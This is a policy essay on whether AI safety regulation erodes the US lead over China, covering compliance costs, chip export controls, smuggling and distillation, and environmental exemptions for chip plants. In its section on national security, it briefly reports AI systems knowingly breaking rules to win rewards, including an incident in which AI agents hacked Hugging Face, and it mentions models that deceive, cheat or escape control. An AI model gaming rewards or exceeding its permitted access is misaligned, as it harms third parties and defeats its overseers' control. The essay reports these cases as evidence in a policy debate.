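An argument can be sound whatever the motives of the people who make it, and some people make this one for reasons of security. Hal Brands, who edited the collection *Geopolitics of AI* (2026), writes that "the bedrock of stability in the AGI era is US advantage" (quoted in Alnajar's review of the book). The political scientist A.F.K. Organski similarly argued in the 1960s that peace is safest when one side is much stronger, because the strong side doesn't need to fight and the weak side doesn't dare to. If AI improves weapons, intelligence and economic growth at the same time, whoever leads in AI might gain that kind of strength. If the leader were a government that ignored safety, it could set the terms for everyone else and might also lose control of its systems.

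Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the version of the argument that takes safety most seriously in a June 2024 essay. He argued that a country with a healthy lead can "cash in" part of it, for example by spending extra months on alignment (making an AI pursue the goals its developers intend) at the most dangerous moment, and can then negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. A country level with its rival can't pause without falling behind. This fits the race models of Armstrong and others, in which a larger margin leaves room for more precautions. On this view, a country should save its lead for safety and would be foolish to use it up early on rules that achieve little. Aschenbrenner later founded an investment fund, which now reportedly manages over $1.5 billion, mostly in energy, chips and data centres.

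Rendall and colleagues object that the plan depends on a government that would use its lead to improve safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. No team in the 43 Intelligence Rising games delayed the final technology because of safety concerns. Rendall and colleagues also say that China might attack before an American lead became decisive, and that a monopoly on superintelligence could help a would-be dictator inside the United States. Someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's reasoning therefore has reason to want a binding promise now about when the lead will be used for safety, and a safety law can be such a promise.

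Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the policy of winning the AI race first and regulating afterwards. Its supporters believe that each month gained is worth more to national security than any near-term reduction in risk from oversight. Abiri argues that this makes sense only if leads last, safety rules cause a serious delay, and speed makes a country safer on balance, and that all three assumptions are false.

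### Do leads last?

Abiri's main evidence comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index. On Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. During 2024 the gap fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and from 24.3 points to 1.6 on MATH, a mathematics test. The gaps narrowed even though American private investment was $109 billion in 2024, against $9.3 billion in China. Abiri attributes this to AI techniques soon becoming cheap and public. Between November 2022 and October 2024 the price of running a model of a given quality fell 280-fold, and about two-thirds of the large general-purpose models released in 2023 were open.

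These figures are almost two years old, and they made the race look closer than it was. By the end of 2024 the best models from both countries scored near the top of MMLU, so the test left little room for a gap. Chatbot Arena's ratings have an arbitrary zero, so a 1.7% difference in ratings does not mean a 1.7% difference in ability. Chinese models also did not reach the equality that Abiri describes. In late 2026 they were still about six or seven months behind, which is close to their average lag since 2023.

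This lag is compatible with part of Abiri's argument. If Chinese developers match each American model after seven months, no American model keeps its edge for long, even though the United States is always ahead. Whether moving faster would widen the lead depends on how Chinese developers advance. Suppose American developers gained two months by dropping a testing rule. If Chinese developers advance mainly by learning from American models, they would still match the new models seven months later. Both countries would be two months further on, and the lead would be the same. But if Chinese developers advance mainly through their own research and chips, their timetable wouldn't change, and the American lead would grow to nine months.

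The best reply to Abiri is that a lead in hardware lasts longer than a lead in ideas. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* argues that the outcome "all comes down to compute", because the supply of the best chips depends on America and its allies. In a debate covered by IT Brief New Zealand, Lindsay Gorman of the German Marshall Fund similarly quoted the head of DeepSeek as saying that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on advanced chips were.

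Even so, compute doesn't seem to determine the whole lead. In *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*, on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander estimates that the United States has ten times China's compute and that this gives it a lead of one to two years. His tenfold figure falls between estimates based on where the compute is located, which give a ratio of about seven, and those based on who owns it, which go up to 16. If Alexander's conversion from compute to time is right, the measured lag of seven months is 40% to 70% shorter than expected. Copying may explain some of the difference, and Chinese developers may also put a larger share of their chips into their best models.

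The more durable the lead in chips, the weaker the case for giving up safety rules to protect it. Because a testing law doesn't take away any chips, it can shorten the lead only by adding cost and delay. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how large the cost and delay are.

### Do safety rules slow developers down?

Abiri's evidence comes mostly from other industries. In the U, financial firms that used a "sandbox", a supervised scheme for trying out new products, were authorised 40% faster than usual. In the United States, the median review time for new drugs fell from 26.6 months to 9.9 after a 1992 law and later reforms set fixed deadlines and funded more reviewers. Abiri also cites research on environmental rules, including a 2017 review that found such rules generally have small effects on competitiveness. In an example closer to AI, IBM reported in 2024 that common standards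 for recording where data came from had cut the time needed to clear outside data by 58%.

This evidence shows that firms can move faster under good rules than bad ones, but it is weaker support for the claim that they move faster with rules than without them. The sandbox helped firms get through a regulator's process more quickly, but firms outside financial regulation have no such process. A survey that Abiri presents as early evidence on AI regulation asked investors about digital assets. Even an efficient drug-style review, at 9.9 months, would last longer than the American lead in AI.

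Abiri's most relevant example counts against the claim that oversight barely slows developers. To show that Chinese developers also face rules, Abiri reports that a mandatory security assessment delayed Baidu's ERNIE Bot by about six months in 2023. If an American rule caused the same delay today, it would use up almost all of the public lead. But the delays in China became shorter. According to Abiri, most leading Chinese models passed in weeks once the paperwork was standard, and regulators had registered 346 AI services by March 2025.

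Alexander tries to calculate what a safety law costs a frontier developer, a figure Abiri does not give. The estimate covers laws like those in California and New York, which require the largest companies to publish safety policies, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report dangerous results. Alexander puts the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that do such testing, at $5 million and $15 million, and allows $25 million for a large company to do the same work. That is 0.1% of $25 billion, the low end of what Alexander expected GPT-6 to cost to train. People at AI companies told Alexander that staff time, complexity and delay would raise the total to about 1%. Safety advocates may next ask for outside audits and chips that report their location, which might add another 1%.

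If everything costs 2% more, a fixed budget buys about 2% less. A developer that could afford ten times China's compute would then be able to afford about 9.8 times (10 ÷ 1.02). The percentage lost would be the same if the starting advantage were seven or 16 times.

Alexander estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute is worth 12 to 24 months, so we can also express these costs as time. If each doubling of compute is worth the same number of months, a rule that raises costs by a share x shortens the lead by log₁₀(1 + x) times 12 to 24 months. The table applies this formula to Alexander's cost estimates and to some much larger cost increases.

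| Added cost of a training run | Compute advantage left, from 10 times | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (testing alone) | 9.99 times | 4 to 8 hours |
| 1% (testing, staff and delay) | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| 2% (with audits and chip tracking) | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| 10% (if the 1% is ten times too low) | 9.1 times | 2 to 4 weeks |
| 27% (safety work rises from 5% to 25% of compute) | 7.9 times | 1.2 to 2.5 months |
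| 100% (ten rules that each add 10%) | 5 times | 3.6 to 7.2 months |

The 27% row uses the mandate Gan modelled, which cuts compute for everything except safety from 95% of the total to 75%. Only the last row comes close to the measured American lead, and Alexander agrees that burdens that large could change the outcome of a close race.

The 1% is a rough guess based on the budgets of two small organisations, a forecast of training costs and conversations with company staff whom Alexander doesn't name. Alexander also writes as a supporter of AI safety rules. If training costs less than forecast, the share rises, because the cost of testing doesn't fall with the size of the run. For example, 1% of a $25 billion run is $250 million, but that amount would be 25% of a $1 billion run, which is close to the table's 27% row. A firmer estimate would need companies' own accounts of the staff hours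 and weeks of delay caused by each rule.

Treating delay as a cost in money is a bigger weakness, because a company can't always make up lost time by spending more. Suppose a law required a two-month review before each release. If the company could train its next model during the review, its public lead would fall only once, from seven months to five. But if it had to wait for approval before starting the next model, and it normally produced one every six months, each new model would take eight months and put it another two months behind schedule. A rival that kept to its own schedule would catch up after three and a half models, or 28 months. Complying could cost the same amount of money in both cases, even though the effects on the race would be very different.

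Rules on how people use AI may also cost more than rules on how companies build it. Alexander cites Colorado's 2024 law against algorithmic discrimination, which requires schools, hospitals and employers to assess their AI systems every year and to hear appeals. Those costs fall on thousands of small organisations, some of which may decide not to use AI at all. China's strategy, as Alexander describes it, is to accept somewhat weaker models and get ahead by using them in factories, drones and public services. The calculation also leaves out environmental limits, which can stop a data centre from opening and so reduce the available compute.

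Alexander compares the 1% or 2% with the effect of chip sales. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, projected that the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if nobody smuggled chips, ten times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate, and about twice as much if Washington allowed the chip sales it was then considering. Alexander notes that some of the loudest opponents of safety rules, including David Sacks, wanted to loosen the export controls. Sacks has argued that the United States is better off if Chinese AI depends on American chips than if China learns to make its own. Someone with that view can't easily object to a safety rule on the grounds that it reduces the American advantage in compute by 2%.

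### Does speed make a country safer?

Abiri considers threats over three periods. In the near term, AI makes propaganda and fraud cheap. A fake image of an explosion near the Pentagon briefly moved share prices in May 2023. The usual remedies, such as labels that show where an image came from, depend on binding rules for companies. Within a few years, AI may help people with little training to make biological weapons. Abiri cites a RAND report which found that language models already lower the barriers by giving step-by-step help. In the longer term, developers might release an AI they can't control or recall.

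The evidence for these threats varies in strength and dates from mid-2025 or earlier. The fake-image and fraud cases are real, but American rules on American companies wouldn't stop a foreign agency from using its own models. For the longer term, Abiri relies on *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario. Abiri also wrongly says that the weights of Meta's Llama 3 (the numbers that make up a trained model) leaked within days. Meta released that model openly, and the leak in 2023 was of the original LLaMA. The wider point still holds, since nobody can recall weights once they are public. Newer evidence strengthens the concern about control. Rendall and colleagues argue that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of a reward, citing investigations from August 2026 into an incident in which OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models.

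Supporters of speed reasonably reply that researchers need advanced systems to learn how such systems fail, so a country that slows down may also learn more slowly how to make AI safe. Abiri answers that researchers already have full access to models that deceive and cheat, but lack understanding. That answer is insufficient, because people often gain understanding by experimenting. Abiri's historical example is more convincing. In 1975 biologists meeting at Asilomar, in California, agreed on strict safety precautions for experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The research continued for decades under such rules without a reported public health incident.

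Some safety rules also protect America's lead over China. California's law requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased model weights. Alexander argues that such measures guard against Chinese spies as well as against dangerous AI escaping, and that chips which report their location would make smuggling harder. If one theft of weights would shorten the US lead by several months, a rule that delayed developers by a week but made theft slightly less likely could lengthen the expected lead. Alexander therefore thinks it is too early to tell whether safety rules slow America down relative to China or speed it up.

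In a 2025 paper quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang warn that officials might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed unacceptable. They compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red". Schmidt and Wang had both urged Washington to beat China, and so helped to create the pressure they warn about.

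Whether the gamble makes sense depends on how much of the lead a rule uses up and how much danger it removes. Suppose that winning is worth 1, losing 0 and a disaster −4. Suppose too that losing the whole lead of about 200 days would cut the chance of winning by 50 percentage points, and that shorter delays would cut it in proportion. A rule that uses up six days, the high end for Alexander's 2%, then lowers the chance of winning by 1.5 points. Even if every disaster it prevents becomes a defeat instead, the rule is worth having if it lowers the risk of disaster by about 0.4 points. A rule that uses up two months lowers the chance of winning by 15 points, so it must lower the risk of disaster by 3.75 points to be worth having. An official who puts the total risk of disaster at 2% could reasonably accept the six-day rule and refuse the two-month one, while one who puts it at 15% might accept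 both.

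## Have chip export controls bought time for caution or sped up the race?

A safety rule that delays AI developers by two months is easier to accept for a country with a 12-month lead than for one with a six-month lead. A government worried that caution will erode its lead could therefore try to lengthen it. The United States has tried to do this since October 2022 by restricting the AI chips and chip-making machines that China can buy. Supporters of these export controls argue that a secure lead allows the leading country to slow down. Critics argue that the controls convince China that the United States is hostile, push it to build its own chips and give the two governments less reason to cooperate.

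### How the controls work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, decides which chips need an export licence mainly by their speed. It calculates a chip's total processing performance (TPP) by multiplying the number of operations the chip can do each second, in trillions, by the number of bits in each operation. The main threshold is a TPP of 4,800, which a chip reaches with 600 trillion operations a second at 8 bits or 300 trillion at 16 bits (GOMSA, 2026). Nvidia's H100 has a TPP of about 16,000.

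A chip over the threshold can still go to China if BIS grants a licence. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse almost every application, while under case-by-case review they judge each one on its merits. BIS can therefore open or close the Chinese market by switching between these policies, without changing the threshold.

The controls also reach beyond American exporters. Foreign companies may need a BIS licence if they send American chips on to another country or make products that depend on American technology. BIS added two rules on such foreign-made products in December 2024, for goods destined for military users, according to Fortnam's *New controls to deter China’s chip advancements include extraterritorial measures* (2024). Separate rules restrict the machines that make chips, since a country with the best machines would soon not need to import chips.

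Until November 2026, Chinese companies could generally rent restricted chips in data centres outside China. A new rule requires a licence to send chips to any data centre worldwide that gives Chinese-headquartered companies access to more than 12 million TPP. That is about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) explains that a company can't avoid the limit by spreading its chips over linked sites, and that a seller must find out who owns the data centre's customers. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) adds that chips already in place can also need a licence if the data centre later starts renting them to Chinese companies.

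### Tighter, looser and tighter again

The first broad US chip controls came in October 2022. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* describes how the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed several gaps in them a year later. BIS stopped judging chips by how fast they exchange data with other chips and instead used performance density, which is computing power relative to the chip's area. It also extended the licence requirement to 43 countries to make it harder for China to buy through intermediaries.

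In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration went further with its AI diffusion rule, which divided the world into three groups. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, dozens of countries, including India and Poland, faced national caps, and China and other countries under arms embargoes could buy none. Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the rule to the Allied rationing system of the First World War. One reason for the rule was the growth of data centres in Malaysia, which had added about three gigawatts of capacity in a few years. Dylan Patel, a chip analyst interviewed in ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, said that much of this capacity served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and repealed it in November 2026.

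Trump's officials also changed course on individual chips. In April 2025 they required a licence for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier controls, and in July they relented. In December, after meeting Xi Jinping, Trump said that Nvidia could sell the much stronger H200 to approved Chinese customers. The chips would pass through the United States for inspection, and the government would collect a 25% duty on them there. The GAIN AI Act would have made chipmakers serve American customers first, but Congress left it out of the annual defence bill that month, as Mondaq's *Congress Moves Forward With AI Measures In Key Defense Legislation* (2025) reports.

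The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put Trump's decision into law in January. Chips with a total processing performance below 21,000 and limited memory speed moved from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review. Sales of a chip to China could not exceed half the number shipped to American customers, and an independent American laboratory had to test samples from each shipment.

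The policy changed again after 29 October 2026, when The New York Times reported on Megaspeed, a Singaporean data-centre company and major Nvidia customer already accused of passing restricted chips to China. American intelligence officials had concluded that a former Megaspeed executive close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was a Chinese intelligence asset. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Beijing calls the spying claim unfounded. Within four weeks the Commerce Department issued the remote-access rule, Nvidia stopped shipping H200s to China, and the department put Megaspeed on its Entity List, which cuts companies off from American technology unless they have a licence (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). On 3 December Huang told the Senate Banking Committee that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, Nvidia's place in geopolitics"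 (KIOS, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee*, 2026).

On the day of that hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, approved adding three export-control bills to the annual defence bill. He was the last congressional leader whose approval they needed, according to The Business Times' *US Congress moves closer to adopting tougher China AI chip curbs*. Congress has not yet passed the package, though it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

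- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales to China of chips as advanced as Nvidia's Blackwell generation, which came after the H200. The Business Times reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, whereas Lau and colleagues describe an updated draft as a permanent ban.
- The Chip Security Act would require exported AI chips to have a way of tracking their location or monitoring stocks.
- The Match Act would have American officials negotiate with allies over chip-making machines and then apply American controls to foreign toolmakers. A late change would let companies such as ASML service restricted machines in China with American permission.

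The scandal better explains when these measures came than what they contain, because the three bills were in the Senate's version of the defence bill before Huang resigned, and lawyers had long expected the remote-access rule.

### Can a longer lead make up for more hostility?

Both arguments about export controls fit into one formula from the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which the risk of disaster is 1 − Δ/e, where Δ is the lead and e is enmity. With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the risk is 60%. If export controls lengthen the lead to 0.3 and change nothing else, the risk falls to 40%. If they also raise enmity to 0.75, the risk returns to 60%, and at an enmity of 1 it reaches 70%.

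In this model, a control reduces the danger only if it lengthens the lead by a larger proportion than it raises enmity. It must also lengthen the lead substantially, because Jensen and colleagues found that a modest advantage in compute can raise the risk, while a very large one would lower it.

Nobody can measure exactly how much hostility the controls create, but there is some evidence of how Beijing reacts. China's Commerce Ministry promised unspecified countermeasures after the remote-access rule, according to *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (The Vanguard USA, 2026). Yet the two governments have continued to bargain, sometimes over the controls themselves. In November 2025, after trade talks with China, BIS suspended for one year a rule that extended its restrictions to companies at least half owned by blacklisted firms, according to *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule"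 For One Year* (Swanson, 2025). Those talks were about trade, so they are weak evidence on whether the controls have made an agreement on AI safety harder to reach.

### What happened to China's chips?

Controls on chipmaking machines and memory have limited China's chip production more clearly than controls on finished chips have limited its imports. Epoch AI finds that Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, is about half as fast as Nvidia's H100 from 2022. Its Chinese manufacturer, SMIC, can't buy the most advanced lithography machines and fits about half as many transistors into each square millimetre as TSMC does. Epoch doesn't expect China to have its own versions of those machines until after 2030. Huawei's best chip of 2025 used processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korean firms, and Epoch assumes Huawei will use up its stock of foreign parts in 2026.

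China also pays more for each unit of computing power. Epoch AI assumes that the better version of the Ascend 950 costs about $20,000, half the price of Nvidia's B300, but the B300 does almost seven times as many operations per second. A dollar therefore buys about 3.4 times as much peak speed from Nvidia. For work that depends on memory speed, the two chips may be equally good value.

Critics of the controls are right that China is building its own chips quickly. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, up from 800,000 in 2025. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent* reports that Chinese chipmakers together have delivered 1.65 million and that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has fallen below 60%. But this growth starts from a low base. Supporters of the controls cite estimates like those in the Council on Foreign Relations'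 *China's AI Chip Deficit*, which projects that the total computing power of Huawei's chip output will fall from 5% of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2% in 2027, even on generous assumptions about Huawei's production.

It is less clear that the controls caused this effort. Made in China 2025, Beijing's 2015 industrial plan, already aimed to replace foreign chips. Beijing also restricted American chips itself when the United States loosened its controls. After Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, China restricted H20 imports. When Trump approved H200 sales, Chinese regulators reportedly planned to make buyers explain why domestic suppliers couldn't meet their needs, according to Geo News' *China limits access to Nvidia's H200 chips despite Trump's ban withdrawal* (2025). Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were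 in Hong Kong by November 2026, pending permission to enter the mainland.

Beijing may have learned from the earlier bans that Washington could cut off the supply at any time, so no later offer could win back its trust. Or it may have wanted to protect a young industry. Either way, the pressure to avoid Western chips comes more from the government than from Chinese AI developers, who prefer to train on them when they can get them, as Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* explains.

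The table gives quantities in H100-equivalents to make them easier to compare. It counts each approved chip and each H200 as one H100, because the H200 has the same peak speed as the H100.

| Source of compute | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|
| Nvidia's expected output in 2026 | 23 million |
| Huawei's expected output in 2026 | 880,000 |
| Chips the US had approved for Chinese buyers by May 2026 | about 880,000 |
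| H200s waiting in Hong Kong, November 2026 | about 600,000 |
| Chips smuggled into China through 2025 (median estimate) | 660,000 |
| H20s China imported before the April 2025 restriction | 220,000 |

The export licences that the US had granted by May would have given China about as much new compute as Huawei's whole output for the year. Much of it didn't arrive because the Chinese government held back imports. Chinese import policy may have limited China's compute in 2026 as much as American law did.

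The effect on Chinese models is harder to see, because their lag behind American models has stayed close to its average even as the American share of new compute has grown. The lag would probably be shorter without the controls, because Chinese developers would have bought more of the chips they prefer, but nobody has measured how much shorter.

### Smuggling, renting and copying

Chinese developers have three ways around the controls, and the first is smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates its scale by two methods. One starts from indictments and press investigations, which allege the diversion of almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, then adjusts for undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by how much each sells. The methods give medians of about 530,000 and 700,000 H100-equivalents. This agreement is weaker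 than it looks, because both methods use some of the same cases and the share of smuggling that comes to light could be anywhere from 10% to 80%.

Trade records also point to large-scale smuggling. Epoch AI found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of these exports. The company Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors by November 2025, but Nvidia counted equipment equivalent to only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China.

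The three-month H20 restriction of 2025 gives a rough test of how far smuggling can replace legal sales. China had imported 220,000 H100-equivalents of H20s over 16 months at most, or about 14,000 a month. During the restriction, the Financial Times found more than $1 billion of smuggled chips, which Epoch AI converts to about 44,000 H100-equivalents, or 15,000 a month. Smuggling therefore replaced all of the lost supply when measured by peak speed, but less than a third when measured by value, because legal H20 sales had been worth over $1.1 billion a month. The real share is probably between these figures, since the H20's fast memory makes it more useful than its peak speed suggests, and some of the smuggling would have happened anyway.

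Smuggling on this scale weakens the controls, and better enforcement could make them much more effective. The Institute for Progress projects that ending smuggling would raise the American advantage in new compute in 2026 from tenfold to 31-fold. That would add 6 to 12 months to the American lead, using Scott Alexander's method of converting compute into time. This estimate is too high, because it treats one year's new chips as if they were the whole stock. But the model-testing rules Alexander examined cause a delay of a few days, so even a tenth of the estimated gain would be several times that delay.

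The second way around the controls is to rent chips abroad. Martin Lau, the president of the Chinese technology company Tencent, said that the remote-access rule "sets everyone back in China", according to The Indian Express' *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China as pressure mounts*. His remark suggests that renting mattered to Chinese companies. The same article describes research that found, in leading Chinese models, numerical patterns typical of training on Blackwell chips, which Washington has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. The patterns can't show whether the developers used smuggled chips or rented them abroad, which was usually legal at the time.

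The third way is distillation, which requires access to an American model's answers but no restricted chips. In September 2026, American security agencies accused six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distillation on an industrial scale, The Next Web reported. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters it was one factor among several. Chinese officials have reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

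If the American official is right, chip controls can lengthen the lead in models only to a limited extent. They may also encourage distillation, since copying is most attractive to a company that lacks the computing power to experiment. In October two members of Congress from different parties proposed a bill that would have a federal standards agency write guidance on preventing distillation. One sponsor argued that distillation rewards stealing over innovation (Johnson, 2026, *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks*).

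### Has any government spent its lead on caution?

The argument that a lead leaves room for caution assumes a government willing to use it. American officials have rarely described the controls in those terms, and the stated purposes of the October 2023 and January 2026 rules do not mention time for safety work. The 2023 rule was meant to keep China from getting technology to modernise its military, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The 2026 rule cites the need to maintain American technological superiority.

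The Biden administration came closest to using chip controls to buy time for caution, since it restricted chip exports to China and also issued a safety order at home. Its diffusion rule treated advanced models as dangerous in themselves and controlled exports of the most capable models' weights. But there is no sign that Biden's officials set safety limits because the chip restrictions had lowered the risk of falling behind China. The Trump administration revoked the safety order and abandoned the controls on weights while the American share of new compute was growing.

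At the December hearing, Scott said that "sitting this race out is not an option" and that advanced chips must not reach China. On that view, a longer lead is an end in itself, and there is no point at which to ease off. Elizabeth Warren, the committee's senior Democrat, called for Congress both to rein in "unlimited development of artificial intelligence" and to keep American chips from China's military. She presented keeping chips from China's military as something people should support whatever they think of reining in AI development (Hendrix, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, 2026). She did not argue in her opening statement that holding China back would make it safer to slow down at home.

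The US government once used export law to restrain an American developer. In June 2026 it imposed export controls that forced Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models from public use, then lifted the controls at the end of the month, according to *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026). Critics made a version of the race argument, warning that sudden government orders could undermine American leadership in AI. OpenAI also paused some training in 2026, but that was its own decision.

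Supporters of the argument can reply that a government that hasn't yet slowed down may still intend to. Aschenbrenner's plan, for example, was to save the lead for the most dangerous moment. The reply is fair, but it makes the argument very hard to test, because any year without caution can be explained as saving the lead for later. The argument would be easier to believe if a government named in advance the AI capabilities at which it would start using its lead to slow down.

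### Security as a reason to sell and a reason to refuse

BIS has cited national security both to tighten and to loosen chip controls. In October 2023 it said that further restricting China's access to chips would protect national security. In January 2026 it found that making some of those chips easier to sell to China was necessary to "ensure the national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, said that controlled H200 sales would strengthen the American technology ecosystem.

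Supporters of selling chips to China, such as David Sacks, want the country to stay dependent on American technology. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, officials seem to have concluded that selling the H200 while holding back Blackwell could slow China's push for independence without giving up the American lead. In *AI American Dream*, Feith argues for keeping the controls, citing an estimate that Huawei will make only 1% to 2% as much AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026. On that view, the United States doesn't need to sell chips to China to stop Huawei from catching up.

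So far the evidence counts against the plan to keep China dependent. The plan relied on China buying the chips, and Beijing turned most of them away. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told TechCrunch that China had largely refused to accept H200s even before Nvidia stopped shipping. Nvidia still sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended in October 2026.

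Lobbying explains the loosening at least as well as any theory of dependence. Huang had lobbied for months before Trump approved H200 exports, and Nvidia, with White House backing, led the campaign that kept the GAIN AI Act out of the 2025 defence bill. The act's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, told Huang at the hearing that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to defeat it. But lobbying can't explain the tightening of late 2026, which goes against Nvidia's interests. By then the Megaspeed affair had made Nvidia a poor advocate, and members of both parties were competing to be tougher on chip sales.

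Export controls are themselves a costly limit on industry. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the remote-access rule could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion in the next year. The US administration wrote the rule even though it generally opposes regulation, and in January the House Foreign Affairs Committee had voted 42–2 for the AI Overwatch Act, Kasanmascheff (2026) reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*.

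Rules justified by national security also face fewer procedural obstacles. Trump has ordered agencies to find ten rules to repeal for every new one, but BIS exempted its January rule, saying the rule's main benefit was national security. Export law also let BIS skip the usual public comment period.

Companies have accepted measures they had called impractical. An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking chips was untested and might be technically impossible. Three days before the Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require many of its overseas cloud customers to use software that can report where its chips are. This software could also help rival countries check each other's compliance with an agreement.

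Rivalry can therefore make a government more willing to regulate, at least when the rule restricts sales to the rival. But such a rule doesn't slow data-centre construction at home and may speed it up. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the remote-access rule would not reduce the company's total revenue because it had a backlog of orders for its newest chips. While chips are scarce, one that can't go to a data centre serving Chinese customers will probably go to another buyer, and most of the largest buyers are American.

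## Has the race weakened environmental rules for data centres and chip plants?

American environmental law makes federal agencies study the effects of a data centre or chip plant before they support it, and limits how much the finished project may pollute. Since 2024, Congress and two presidents have tried to speed up these steps, citing national security each time, but they have disagreed about whether projects built faster should also face weaker environmental conditions.

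### Reviews and permits

The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which Congress passed in 1969, requires federal agencies to examine the environmental effects of any "major federal action" before they take it. A company that builds a data centre on its own land with its own money usually doesn't need a NEPA review. The law applies when the project needs something from the federal government, such as land, a large grant or permission to fill a wetland.

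If the project is likely to do significant harm, the agency writes an environmental impact statement comparing alternatives and invites public comment. If the agency isn't sure, it writes a shorter environmental assessment to find out. It can skip both if the project falls under a categorical exclusion, which covers a type of action, such as buying machinery, that an agency has already found normally has no significant effect. NEPA allows an agency to approve a harmful project once it has properly studied the damage. But opponents can sue over a poor study, and developers fear the lawsuits as well as the paperwork.

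Pollution permits, by contrast, set limits. Under the Clean Air Act's New Source Review programme, a company needs a permit before it builds a source of air pollution. Major sources must install strong pollution controls, while minor sources face lighter rules that vary by state. A data centre's servers emit nothing on site, so its air permits depend on its backup generators and any power plant of its own. The Clean Water Act also requires permits to discharge wastewater or to fill wetlands and streams. For routine work, the Army Corps of Engineers can issue a nationwide permit, which approves a class of projects in advance.

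State agencies issue most air permits, and a state permit doesn't trigger a NEPA review. Exempting data centres from NEPA therefore doesn't help a company waiting for an air permit.

### The chip-plant exemption

In 2022 Congress set aside about $52 billion to bring chip manufacturing back to the United States. Because the subsidies were federal money, they could trigger reviews under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), even for plants that already had their permits and were under construction, according to the *Building Chips in America Act One Pager* (2024) from Senator Mark Kelly's office.

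In October 2024, President Biden signed a law that exempted many subsidised chip plants from review under the National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA). The law, Congress' *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024), exempted a plant if construction had started by the end of 2024, if its subsidy was only a loan or loan guarantee, or if grants covered no more than 10% of the cost. It also created a categorical exclusion from detailed review for plants that would at most double the developed area of an existing site. Plants still needed pollution permits, and NEPA still applied if they needed some other federal decision.

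Supporters presented the exemption as a way to compete with China. "We cannot afford to lose this race with China," the Republican Jen Kiggans told the House, according to the Congressional Record's *Building Chips in America Act of 2023* (2024). Frank Lucas, who managed the bill, said American technology companies got as much as 90% of their chips from Taiwan and that environmental reviews took four and a half years on average. That average covers only full impact statements, the slowest kind of review, for federal projects of every type.

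Two Democrats, Summer Lee and Frank Pallone, replied that the reviews weren't delaying anything. Stars and Stripes (2024) reported that Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, had once shared the industry's fear that the reviews would cause months or years of delay. But Pallone quoted her later testimony that her department was on track to finish every review before it awarded any money. Lee recalled that earlier chip factories had left Silicon Valley with more Superfund sites (places on the federal list for toxic clean-up) than anywhere else in the country.

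The Senate had passed the bill unanimously in 2023, and the House passed it by 257 to 125, according to Data Center Dynamics. That was only two votes more than the two-thirds majority the House's fast-track procedure requires.

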